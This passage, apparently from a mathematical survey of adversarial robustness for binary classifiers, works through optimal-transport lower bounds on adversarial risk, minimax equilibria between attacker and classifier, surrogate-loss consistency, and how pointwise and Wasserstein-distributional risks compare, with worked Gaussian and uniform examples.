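where $A$ and $B$ range over closed sets. Given $A$, choose $B=A^{-\varepsilon}$. Expanding $B$ by $\varepsilon$ stays inside $A$, so expanding it by $2\varepsilon$ stays inside $A^\varepsilon$, and the right side is at least as large as the left. Given $B$, choose $A=B^\varepsilon$. Every point of $B$ then has its whole $\varepsilon$-ball in $A$, and $A^\varepsilon=B^{2\varepsilon}$, so the left side is at least as large as the right. One can think of $B$ as the part of class 1 that the classifier defends. To defend it, the classifier has to give up all class 0 inputs within $2\varepsilon$ of it.

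### Strassen's theorem and the pairing cost

The lower bound on the risk comes from couplings of the two classes. Charge 1 for each pair of inputs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and nothing for closer pairs. The cheapest coupling has the cost

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(p_0,p_1)}\Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x')>2\varepsilon\big],$$

which is the smallest share of the two classes that must remain in pairs too far apart to merge. Strassen's theorem says that this cost equals the supremum over $B$ above. It follows that

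$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big].$$

One half of Strassen's theorem is a counting argument. Any coupling matches the class 1 mass in $B$ with an equal amount of class 0 mass. Any class 0 mass within $2\varepsilon$ of its match in $B$ lies in $B^{2\varepsilon}$, which contains only $p_0(B^{2\varepsilon})$ of class 0. So at least $p_1(B)-p_0(B^{2\varepsilon})$ of the mass in $B$ must be matched with class 0 mass more than $2\varepsilon$ away.

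The other half is that some coupling comes as close as desired to the bound for the best $B$. This is a case of Kantorovich duality, which equates the minimum cost of a transport plan with the maximum of a dual problem. For finite data, it reduces to a fact about matchings in graphs. Suppose each class has $n$ examples, and draw an edge between two examples of different classes if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. A matching is a set of edges that share no examples, so the attacker can merge all of its pairs at once. If the largest matching has $m$ edges, then $D_\varepsilon=1-m/n$ and $R^*_\varepsilon=m/(2n)$.

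If the classifier gives up on at least one example from every edge, the remaining examples no longer conflict, and it can label the $\varepsilon$-balls around all of them correctly. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the smallest set of examples that touches every edge has exactly $m$ members, so the classifier loses no more examples than the attacker can force it to lose.

Suppose class 0 has examples at 0, 2 and 6, class 1 has examples at 1, 9 and 12, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The example at 1 conflicts with those at 0 and 2, but a matching can include only one of these two pairs. Under attack, the classifier misclassifies the example at 1 and classifies the other five correctly, so its risk is 1/6.

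*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves a parallel theorem for all measurable decision regions, whereas Pydi and Jog's 2019 proof covers closed ones. It defines the cost of a pair of inputs by whether the sets of points the attacker can reach from them are disjoint, while Pydi and Jog use whether the inputs are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The two tests agree in Euclidean space but not in some other spaces.

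### The example solved from both sides

For the two Gaussians, $2\varepsilon=1$. Shifting class 0 to the right by 1 turns it into $N(0,1)$, and the area under both this density and that of $N(1,1)$ is $2Q(0.5)=0.617$. A coupling can therefore pair 61.7% of class 0 with class 1 inputs exactly 1 to the right, and pair the rest arbitrarily. Its cost is at most 0.383.

For the lower bound on $D_\varepsilon$, let $B=[0.5,\infty)$. It contains 69.1% of class 1, and its expansion $[-0.5,\infty)$ contains 30.9% of class 0. The difference, computed from the unrounded values, is 0.383, which equals the cost of the coupling. So $D_\varepsilon=0.383$, the optimal risk is $\tfrac12(1-0.383)=0.309$, and the boundary at 0 is optimal.

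The plan that is best for ordinary Wasserstein distances would have been useless here. It moves every input of class 0 to the right by 2, which is the cheapest plan for every $W_p$ with $p>1$, but all its pairs are then too far apart to merge and it costs 1. Pydi and Jog do derive a bound from Wasserstein distances by applying Markov's inequality:

$$R^*_\varepsilon\ge\tfrac12\Big[1-\Big(\frac{W_p(p_0,p_1)}{2\varepsilon}\Big)^p\Big].$$

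In the example, $W_p=2$ for every $p$, so the right side is negative and the inequality is uninformative. They do have an exact result for the extreme case: $D_\varepsilon=0$ if and only if $W_\infty(p_0,p_1)\le2\varepsilon$. The attacker can then make the two classes indistinguishable, and no classifier beats guessing. For the two Gaussians, this happens once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1.

The optimal classifier can change abruptly at that point. For every budget below 1, the boundary at 0 is optimal, with risk $Q(1-\varepsilon)$. Above 1, its risk exceeds 1/2, so a classifier that always gives the same answer does better.

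When the two classes have unequal variances, the best boundary depends on the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$. Let class 1 be $N(0,4)$, with density $f$, and class 0 be $N(0,1)$, with density $g$. The best classifier assigns label 1 to inputs further than $m$ from 0, and Pydi and Jog show that $m$ solves $f(m+\varepsilon)=g(m-\varepsilon)$. Without an attacker, $m=1.36$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, $m=2.35$ and the optimal risk is 0.455. Keeping the boundary at 1.36 under this attack would give a risk of 0.52, which is worse than guessing.

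Bhagoji and colleagues solve the Gaussian problem in any dimension, for classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a common covariance. A linear classifier is optimal, and the best attack shifts each class by a constant vector towards the other. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ and the covariance is the identity, the attack reduces each $|\mu_i|$ by $\min(|\mu_i|,\varepsilon)$, so any feature with $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$ no longer helps to distinguish the classes.

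Adding a second coordinate with means $-0.3$ and $0.3$ to the running example lowers the Bayes error from 0.159 to 0.148, because the new feature carries some information. The adversarial risk at $\varepsilon=0.5$ stays at 0.309, because the attacker can erase that information. No classifier minimizes both the clean error and the adversarial risk, since the first requires using the new feature and the second requires ignoring it.

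### The worst pair of distributions

So far the attacker has moved individual inputs. The distributional description adds a second way to compute the same risk. Suppose the attacker commits in advance to a pair of perturbed distributions, $p_0'$ in the $W_\infty$ ball around $p_0$ and $p_1'$ in the ball around $p_1$, and the classifier may then respond. The classifier now faces an ordinary classification problem, and its lowest error is the Bayes error of the pair,

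$$\tfrac12\big[1-\mathrm{TV}(p_0',p_1')\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. It equals $D_0$, the pairing cost at a budget of zero.

Pydi and Jog show that $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest total variation distance between the two balls:

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\min\big\{\mathrm{TV}(p_0',p_1')\;:\;W_\infty(p_0,p_0')\le\varepsilon,\ W_\infty(p_1,p_1')\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

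*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) is credited with a similar result. To see why it holds, we take an optimal coupling of $p_0$ and $p_1$ and move both members of every close pair to their midpoint, leaving the other pairs alone. No input moves further than $\varepsilon$, and the perturbed distributions agree on all the mass in close pairs, so their total variation distance is at most $D_\varepsilon$.

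Conversely, any pair $p_0'$ and $p_1'$ in the two balls has a coupling that pairs each point with itself, except on a mass of $\mathrm{TV}(p_0',p_1')$. Each point paired with itself comes from a class 0 input at most $\varepsilon$ away and a class 1 input at most $\varepsilon$ away. These two inputs are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so pairing them gives a coupling of the original classes with cost at most $\mathrm{TV}(p_0',p_1')$.

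The optimal adversarial risk is therefore the largest Bayes error over all pairs in the two balls:

$$\min_A\ \max_{p_0',p_1'}\ \tfrac12\big[p_0'(A)+p_1'(A^c)\big]\;=\;\max_{p_0',p_1'}\ \min_A\ \tfrac12\big[p_0'(A)+p_1'(A^c)\big].$$

The classifier is chosen before the attack on the left and after it on the right. Going second is usually an advantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, but here the order does not change the value.

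For the two Gaussians, the worst pair is $N(-0.5,1)$ and $N(0.5,1)$, in which each class has moved 0.5 towards the other. Its Bayes error is $Q(0.5)=0.309$. The classifier with its boundary at 0 and this pair form a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, and neither side randomises.

The equality depends on letting the attacker choose distributions instead of transport maps, because splitting the mass at a point can help the attacker even with two classes. Suppose class 0 is entirely at 0, half of class 1 is at $-1$ and half at 1, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The attacker can split class 0 between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and move class 1 to the same two points, so that the classes coincide and every classifier has an error of 1/2. An attacker limited to maps could send class 0 to only one of the two points. A classifier could then correctly label the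 half of class 1 at the other point, which would reduce its error to 1/4.

### Unequal class probabilities

Suppose class 0 is $T$ times as common as class 1, with $T\ge1$. The attacker now has more of class 0 than it needs, since each class 1 input requires only one partner. It can choose which part of class 0 to use. Pydi and Jog prove a version of Strassen's theorem for measures of unequal total mass, and obtain

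$$R^*_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{T+1}\Big[1-\inf_{q\,\le\,Tp_0}D_\varepsilon(q,p_1)\Big].$$

Here $q$ is a probability distribution that takes its mass from the $T$ units of class 0, so $q(S)\le T\,p_0(S)$ for every set $S$. As before, the classifier misclassifies at least one unit of mass, out of $T+1$ in total, for every unit of class 1 that the attacker pairs with class 0.

Suppose class 0 is three times as common as class 1 in the Gaussian example, so the classes have weights 3/4 and 1/4. Without an attacker, the best boundary moves from 0 to 0.55, because errors on class 0 now carry more weight, and the Bayes error is 0.127. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the best boundary for the same shifted pair as before, $N(-0.5,1)$ and $N(0.5,1)$, is at $\ln3\approx1.10$, and its error is 0.223.

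The adversarial risk of that boundary on the original classes is also 0.223, since shifting each class by 0.5 is the attacker's best response to any boundary of this kind. Any classifier gives an upper bound on the optimal risk, and any pair of distributions the attacker can produce gives a lower bound. The two bounds are equal here, so both the boundary and the pair are optimal. Solving the formula for the pairing cost gives 0.11, so the attacker can find a partner within reach for 89% of class 1. A classifier that always predicts 0 would have a risk of 0.25, which is only slightly worse.

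### Where the equilibrium exists

On $\mathbb R^d$, both an optimal region and a worst pair exist. Pydi and Jog prove this with a theory that Huber and Strassen published in 1973 for hypothesis tests between two sets of distributions. It requires the attacked probability $v(A)=p(A^\varepsilon)$ to satisfy

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B).$$

Set expansions have this property because the expansion of a union is the union of the expansions, and the expansion of an intersection lies inside the intersection of the expansions. Pydi and Jog state the theorem for Lebesgue measurable regions, for which the risk can be undefined if the classes lack densities. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, remove the need for densities and show that some optimal region is Borel.

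For other complete separable metric spaces, Pydi and Jog assume the midpoint property, meaning that any two points have a point halfway between them. The order of moves still doesn't matter, and the two sides can come as close to an equilibrium as desired. However, their theorems guarantee a worst pair of distributions only when the classes are equally likely, and they don't guarantee an optimal region in either case.

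The formula $R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$ needs the midpoint property too, although Pydi and Jog state its general version without it. In a space with just two points at distance 1, one class at each, and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attacker can't move anything, so the optimal risk is zero. But the two points are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so $D_\varepsilon=0$ and the formula gives 1/2. The derivation fails at the step $A^\varepsilon=B^{2\varepsilon}$, because expanding a set twice by 0.5 adds nothing, while expanding it once by 1 adds the other point. The version by Bhagoji and colleagues gives the right answer, because the sets the attacker can reach from the two points are disjoint.

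A hard cap on distance also matters. Pydi and Jog contrast their result with one by Pinot and colleagues (2020), who proved that no Nash equilibrium exists when the attacker is penalized for perturbing inputs instead of being limited by a cap. In a small example of how this can happen, class 0 is at 0 and class 1 is at 1, and the two are equally likely. The attacker's payoff is 1 for an error, minus 1.5 per unit of distance moved.

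If the attacker commits first, it leaves both inputs in place and the value is zero, because merging the classes means moving the inputs a total distance of 1, and the transport cost exceeds the gain from the single error this forces. If the classifier commits first, its boundary must lie between the two classes. With a boundary at 1/2, the attacker moves each input by 1/2. Each move has a transport cost of 0.75 and causes an error worth 1, so the attacker's average net gain is 0.25. No other region does better for the classifier. The order of moves now matters, so there is no pure equilibrium.

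A randomised classifier closes the gap. If the probability of answering 1 rises steadily from 0 to 1 between the two classes, moving an input by a distance $t$ raises the chance of an error by only $t$ and incurs a penalty of $1.5t$, so the attacker gains nothing. Meunier and colleagues proved that equilibria exist for randomised classifiers from a parametrised family.

### Lower bounds for image data sets

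For a finite data set, the largest matching gives the lowest risk that any classifier can achieve, and one can compute this risk without training a model.

Bhagoji and colleagues did this for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class. They compared the optimum with the loss of neural networks they had adversarially trained against attacks with a Euclidean budget. The networks' loss was higher than the optimum, and the gap grew with the budget. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

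The gap was largest on CIFAR-10. An attacker would need a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing, yet training broke down at the smallest radius. Overlap between the classes in the sample therefore can't explain the failure. The measured losses may also understate the gap, because the researchers attacked the networks with a gradient method that doesn't always find the worst perturbation.

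Pydi and Jog made the same calculation for classes 3 and 5 of these collections and of SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They sampled 5,000 images per class for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and considered Euclidean attacks and attacks that cap the change in each pixel value. Most images were so far from the other class that the optimal risk stayed at zero even for large budgets. On CIFAR-10, it was zero even when the attacker could change every pixel value by 40/255 of its range. Bhagoji and colleagues also found their classes very well separated under this kind of attack.

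Like the multiclass optima, these values describe only the sampled images. On average over random samples, the optimal risk for the sample is at most the optimal risk for the population, because the best region can be fitted to the sample. A high value would therefore be evidence that the task is hard, but a value of zero does not show whether it is.

To get bounds above zero, Pydi and Jog replaced each image with a Gaussian centred on it. They first matched the images, then coupled the Gaussians within each matched pair using the solution for two Gaussians. For CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 3, the lower bound rose from 0 to 0.25 when the standard deviation of the Gaussians was half the mean distance between images of the two classes.

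They interpret this as a limit on classifiers trained with added Gaussian noise, but the bound applies only when the attacked inputs come from the noisy distribution. A classifier trained on noisy images but attacked on clean ones may have a lower risk.

### Surrogate losses

Training can't minimise the 0-1 loss by following gradients, because the loss is flat wherever it doesn't jump. Instead, the classifier produces a score $f(x)$, whose sign gives the label, and training minimises a surrogate loss $\phi$ that decreases as the score moves in the right direction. For equally likely classes, the adversarial surrogate risk is

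$$R^\phi_\varepsilon(f)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_1}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\phi(f(x'))\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_0}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\phi(-f(x'))\Big].$$

Adversarial training is consistent if driving this risk to its minimum also drives the adversarial error rate to its minimum. Whether it is consistent depends on the worst pair of distributions.

Frank and Niles-Weed had extended the duality to surrogate losses in their 2022 paper, for any continuous, nonnegative loss that never increases with the score and tends to zero as the score grows. Suppose the attacker commits to a pair $(p_0',p_1')$, and let $\eta'(x)$ be the probability that an attacked input at $x$ belongs to class 1. The best score at $x$ has an expected loss of

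$$C_\phi(\eta')=\inf_{\alpha}\big\{\eta'\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta')\phi(-\alpha)\big\}.$$

The lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the maximum, over all pairs of distributions in the two $W_\infty$ balls, of the average of $C_\phi(\eta')$, and some pair attains this maximum. For the 0-1 loss, $C(\eta')=\min(\eta',1-\eta')$, so the average is the Bayes error. Any worst pair for the surrogate is also a worst pair for the 0-1 loss.

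Frank and Niles-Weed show that a surrogate is consistent for every data distribution if and only if $C_\phi(1/2)<\phi(0)$. This means that when the two classes are equally likely at a point, some score must have a lower expected surrogate loss than a score of zero.

| Loss $\phi(\alpha)$ | $\phi(0)$ | $C_\phi(1/2)$ | Consistent for every distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, $\max(0,1-\alpha)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
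| Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| $\rho$-margin, $\min(1,\max(0,1-\alpha/\rho))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |

Every convex loss fails the test, because the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is never below $\phi(0)$. Meunier and colleagues already showed in 2022 that convex losses aren't consistent for every distribution. The hinge and logistic losses, which are convex, are consistent when there is no attacker.

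Scores near zero cause the failure. Suppose both classes are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the budget is 2, so the attacker can move any input to any other. Let the score be $1/n$ at the point 0 and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The surrogate risk is $\phi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\phi(0)$, the minimum for a convex loss. But the attacker can always reach a score of the wrong sign, so the error rate is 1 for every $n$, while predicting the same label everywhere would give an error rate of 1/2.

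If $C_\phi(1/2)<\phi(0)$, scores close to zero are not nearly optimal for any value of $\eta'$. Frank and Niles-Weed combine this fact with the worst pair in their proof. When the adversarial surrogate risk of a sequence of scores approaches its minimum, their ordinary surrogate risk on the worst pair also approaches its minimum. The scores therefore stay away from zero on nearly all of the attacked data, so small differences in the score cannot change the label there.

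A convex loss may still be consistent for a particular distribution. Natalie Frank's *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* restates her criterion for data with a density. A convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack exactly when some worst pair has $\eta^*=1/2$ with probability zero, where $\eta^*$ is the value of $\eta'$ for that pair. Equivalently, for any two optimal regions, every region that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also optimal.

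The Gaussian example satisfies the condition because the densities of $N(-0.5,1)$ and $N(0.5,1)$ are equal only at 0, so adversarial training with the hinge or logistic loss is consistent. When $\varepsilon \ge 1$, however, the attacker makes the two class distributions identical, so $\eta^*$ is 1/2 everywhere and consistency fails.

The criterion can fail in simple settings, although Frank describes the known failures as atypical. For the uniform classes on $[-1,0]$ and $[0,1]$ from the start, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the optimal risk is 0.1, and every boundary between −0.1 and 0.1 attains it. Suppose the score is $-1$ to the left of −0.1 and 1 to the right of 0.1, and alternates rapidly between tiny positive and negative values in the middle. As these values shrink, the hinge risk approaches its minimum, 0.2. But the attacker can cause errors on all inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, so the error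 rate is 0.2, twice the optimum.

Consistency says nothing about speed, which is the new matter in Frank's 2025 paper. The bounds compare the excess error (the adversarial error rate minus its optimum) with the excess surrogate risk. If $\eta^*$ is at least $a$ away from 1/2 with probability one under a worst pair for the surrogate, and $C_\phi(1/2-a)<\phi(0)$, then

$$\text{excess error}\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C_\phi(1/2-a)}\cdot\text{excess surrogate risk}.$$

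For the hinge loss with $a=1/4$, the overall factor is about 5.2. For the $\rho$-margin loss, where one can take $a=0$, the formula also gives 5.2, but this isn't the best possible constant, since Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved the bound with a factor of 1. If the optimal adversarial error is zero, the factor is $1/\phi(0)$ for any loss in the class.

The condition applies to the attacked data, so it can fail even when the clean data satisfies it. For example, two classes at 0 and 1 have no label noise, but an attacker with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can move both to 0.5, where $\eta^*=1/2$.

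For the Gaussian example, no positive $a$ works, because $\eta^*$ passes continuously through 1/2. Frank gives another bound for such cases, which depends on how much of the attacked data has $\eta^*$ close to 1/2. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\eta^*$ is within 0.05 of 1/2 for about 14% of the attacked data. At $\varepsilon=0.95$, that share is more than 95%, and the bound is correspondingly weaker.

Even at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the guarantee is weak. For the hinge loss, Frank's formula turns an excess surrogate risk of 0.001 into a bound of 0.80 on the excess error, which is useless because the excess error can't exceed 0.69. An excess surrogate risk of 0.000001 gives a bound of about 0.036. Part of this weakness comes from how the bound is proved, since Frank attributes a factor of 6 in the formula to the proof method and leaves open whether the bounds are optimal.

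## Finite Wasserstein orders: how far the risks separate and when they still agree

As shown earlier, a $W_p$ ball of finite order contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius, so

$$R_\varepsilon(w)\le\widehat R^{\,p}_\varepsilon(w).$$

This holds for every classifier, and therefore for the optimal risks too. The gap depends mostly on the loss. It is zero if the loss is affine in the input, and infinite for squared loss in linear regression when $p<2$. For the error rate, it is almost always positive and can be large even when the budget is small.

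### One price for the whole budget

When inputs share a budget, the attacker can't simply choose the worst replacement for each one, because distance spent on one input is no longer available for another. Duality makes the choices separate again by putting a price $\lambda$ on each unit of $d(x,x')^p$. For a class with distribution $\mu$ and loss $\phi$,

$$\sup_{W_p(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{x\sim\nu}[\phi(x)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\phi(x')-\lambda\,d(x,x')^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

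Under any plan within the budget, the expected loss is the expectation of $\phi(x')-\lambda d(x,x')^p$ plus $\lambda$ times the expectation of $d(x,x')^p$. The first term is at most the expected supremum and the second is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^p$, so the left side is at most the right side.

To prove equality, Zhang and colleagues treat the worst-case loss as a function of $\rho=\varepsilon^p$ and show that it is concave. If one attack has transport cost $\rho_1$ and another has $\rho_2$, choosing between them by a fair coin toss for each input gives the average cost and the average loss. For $\rho>0$, a concave function equals the minimum of the lines that lie above it. The dual formula is that minimum, where each line has slope $\lambda$ and the expected supremum as its intercept.

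Two papers from 2016 had already proved the formula under general conditions. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt proved it for upper semicontinuous losses, every order $p\ge1$, and any reference distribution on a complete separable metric space. Their proof constructs nearly worst-case distributions from the optimality conditions of the dual problem. Blanchet and Murthy allowed more general transport costs in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. The later proof by Zhang and colleagues does not require upper semicontinuity, so it also covers the 0-1 loss.

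Concavity also makes the worst-case loss, when finite, continuous in the budget at every $\varepsilon>0$, so it can jump only at zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the distribution has all its mass at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss is then 0 when the budget is zero and 1 at every positive budget. The pointwise risk, by contrast, can jump at any budget.

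### Nearest inputs first

For the 0-1 loss, let $D(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the region where the classifier gets the label of $x$ wrong. At price $\lambda$, the attacker either leaves a correctly classified input alone or pays $\lambda D(x)^p$ for an error worth 1. The dual formula becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-\lambda D(x)^p\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

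Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, turned this back into an explicit attack for finite data. Let input $i$ have probability $p_i$ and distance $D_i$, and let $v_i$ be the amount of its mass that ends up misclassified. The attacker solves

$$\max_v\ \sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i D_i^{\,p}\,v_i\le\varepsilon^p,\qquad 0\le v_i\le p_i.$$

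This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with items that can be cut. Here the items have the same value per unit of mass and differ only in how much of the budget they use, so the best strategy is greedy. The attacker moves inputs across the boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out.

Suppose a class has five equally likely inputs at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 from the error region, with $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. Moving the three nearest inputs into that region uses $0.2\times(0.1+0.2+0.5)=0.16$ of the allowed 0.2. The remaining 0.04 is enough to move a fifth of the fourth input's mass, so a distributional attacker achieves an error rate of 0.64. A pointwise attacker reaches only the two nearest inputs, for an error rate of 0.4.

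This attack had to split only one input. More generally, Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst distribution exists for a sample of $N$ points, then there is one with at most $N+1$ points that splits the mass of at most one sample point between two places.

The greedy attack is simple once the distances are known, but Le and colleagues point out that computing them exactly can be difficult for nonlinear classifiers such as neural networks.

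Suppose a pointwise attacker can cause errors on a share $s<1$ of a class. A distributional attacker can make the same moves using at most $s\varepsilon^p$ of the transport budget $\varepsilon^p$, then use the remaining budget, at least $(1-s)\varepsilon^p$, to move some of the remaining mass into the error region. The distributional risk is therefore strictly higher, unless the classifier assigns every input to that class. So for a binary classifier that uses both labels, the two risks are equal at a positive budget only if the pointwise risk is already 1.

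In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call the finite-order attacker strictly stronger than the pointwise one, citing Staib and Jegelka's proposition. That proposition proves only that it is at least as strong, but the accounting argument justifies "strictly" for error rates in all but these exceptional cases.

The gap is also large in relative terms when the budget is small. Take again the two classes spread evenly over $[-1,0]$ and $[0,1]$, with the boundary at 0. The pointwise risk is $\varepsilon$. Under $W_1$, moving the nearest share $s$ of a class across the boundary costs $s^2/2$, so the attacker can afford $s=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$:

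| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Pointwise risk | $W_1$ risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.447 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.141 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |

For every finite $p$, the distributional risk in this example grows like $\varepsilon^{p/(p+1)}$, so its ratio to the pointwise risk tends to infinity as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Most of the class is too far from the boundary for the pointwise attacker to move it across, and that attacker cannot transfer the unused movement to other points. The distributional attacker can leave the distant points in place and move points near the boundary farther than $\varepsilon$.

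### The two risks prefer different classifiers

The pointwise error rate depends only on how many inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of the error region. The distributional error rate depends on how far away the nearest inputs are on average. Ho-Nguyen and Wright make this precise for $p=1$ with the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages a quantity over its worst cases. Let $\mathrm{CVaR}_s(D)$ be the average distance to the error region over the nearest share $s$ of the data. They show that the worst-case error rate is at most $s$ exactly when

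$$s\cdot\mathrm{CVaR}_s(D)\ge\varepsilon .$$

The left side is the transport cost of moving the share $s$ of probability mass nearest the error region into it, so this describes the greedy attack from the defender's side.

For small budgets, they also prove that the classifiers with the lowest $W_1$ risk on a finite data set are those that make the fewest errors and, among these, have the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the error region to the nearest correctly classified input. If the lowest possible share of errors is $s^*$ and the largest margin is $\gamma^*$, the optimal risk is $s^*+\varepsilon/\gamma^*$. The result is for a single ball around the joint distribution.

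Pointwise risk creates no such preference. Let the classes be equally likely, with class 0 at $-1$ and class 1 at $1$, and let the attack budget be 0.2. Boundaries at 0 and 0.5 both have zero pointwise risk. With a separate $W_1$ budget for each class, the attacker can move 20% of each class across the boundary at 0, for a risk of 0.2. If the boundary is at 0.5, the attacker can move about 13% of class 0 and 40% of class 1 across it, for a risk of about 0.27.

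So the two risks, which are equal at $p=\infty$ and therefore rank classifiers the same way there, are not even approximately equal at finite orders. The preference for large margins protects against attacks slightly larger than the stated budget, but it does not help a defender who is sure that no input can move further than 0.2.

### An example in which the optimal risks differ

Let class 0 be uniform on $[0,1]$, let class 1 have all its mass at 0, and let the classes be equally likely. The budget is $\varepsilon=1/4$.

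A pointwise attacker can move two inputs of different classes to the same point if they are at most 1/2 apart, and half of class 0 is within 1/2 of the point 0. The pairing cost $D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)$ is therefore 1/2, and the optimal pointwise risk is $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac12)=1/4$. The rule "class 1 if $x\le1/4$" attains this risk. The attacker can move an input of class 1 as far as 1/4, where the rule still labels it correctly, and can move an input of class 0 into the wrong region only if it starts between 0 and 1/2.

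Under $W_1$, the attacker can make the two classes identical. Halving every input of class 0 gives the uniform distribution on $[0,1/2]$ and moves the mass an average distance of 1/4. Spreading class 1 evenly over the same interval also moves it an average of 1/4. Every classifier then has an error rate of 1/2 on the attacked data. A constant classifier never has an error rate above 1/2, so the optimal $W_1$ risk is 1/2, twice the pointwise value.

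The rule that was optimal against the pointwise attacker does much worse than this. Class 1 is at distance 1/4 from the region labelled 0. The attacker can't bring all of class 1 into that region, because the point 1/4 itself has label 1, but can move a share as close to 1 as desired to points just beyond it. In class 0, the inputs up to 1/4 are already misclassified. Moving the next stretch of length $s$ costs $s^2/2$, so the budget pays for $s=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, and the error rate on class 0 is about 0.957. The $W_1$ risk of the rule is

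$$\tfrac12\,(1+0.957)\approx0.979,$$

compared with a pointwise risk of 0.25.

Pydi and Jog use the same two classes, with a budget of 3/4, to show that the inequality can be strict, but their numbers are wrong. They give the optimal pointwise risk as 3/8. At that budget, the attacker can merge any two inputs up to 1.5 apart, which covers every pair, so their own formula gives $D_\varepsilon=0$ and an optimal risk of 1/2. This equals the $W_1$ value, so the example shows no gap. The classifier they seem to intend assigns label 0 on $[3/4,1]$ and label 1 elsewhere. Its error rate is 3/8 without any attack, but under attack it gets every input wrong.

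The example works for any budget in $[1/4, 1/2)$. In this range the optimal pointwise risk is $\varepsilon$ and the optimal $W_1$ risk is 1/2. The mistake does not affect the inequality.

### Large orders and critical radii

Since $W_p$ tends to $W_\infty$ as $p$ grows, one might expect the distributional risk to fall to the pointwise risk. For a fixed classifier this can fail. Take the rule "class 1 if $x\le1/4$" again, with the budget still at 1/4. The stretch of class 0 that the attacker can add to the existing errors now has length

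$$s=\Big(\frac{p+1}{4^p}\Big)^{1/(p+1)},$$

which tends to 1/4. But moving all of class 1 a distance of 1/4 costs $(1/4)^p$, which is the whole budget for every $p$, so the worst-case error rate on class 1 stays at 1.

| Order $p$ | Risk of the rule "class 1 if $x\le1/4$" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 0.911 |
| 10 | 0.801 |
| 100 | 0.758 |
| Limit as $p\to\infty$ | 0.75 |
| $p=\infty$, or pointwise | 0.25 |

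The radius 1/4 is critical because it equals the distance from class 1 to the error region, but the error region doesn't contain the boundary point at that distance, $x=1/4$. With any larger budget, a pointwise attacker could also move all of class 1 into the error region. Changing the rule to "class 1 if $x<1/4$" relabels only that point, but it has the same effect at radius 1/4 and raises the pointwise risk from 0.25 to 0.75.

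One can bound the error rate at finite $p$ from both sides. For every $\delta>0$, the worst-case error rate on a class lies between

$$\Pr[D(x)\le\varepsilon]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[D(x)\le\varepsilon+\delta]+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\delta}\Big)^p .$$

The last term comes from Markov's inequality, which bounds the mass that can move farther than $\varepsilon+\delta$. Letting $p\to\infty$ and then $\delta\to 0$ shows that the distributional risk tends to $\Pr[D(x)\le\varepsilon]$, the risk for the closed expansion of the error region.

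If the classes have densities on $\mathbb R^d$, the closed expansion gives the pointwise risk, so the distributional risk converges to it as $p$ grows. Convergence can be slow, however. With $\delta=\varepsilon/10$, the last term of the upper bound is 0.39 at $p=10$ and falls below 0.01 only near $p=50$.

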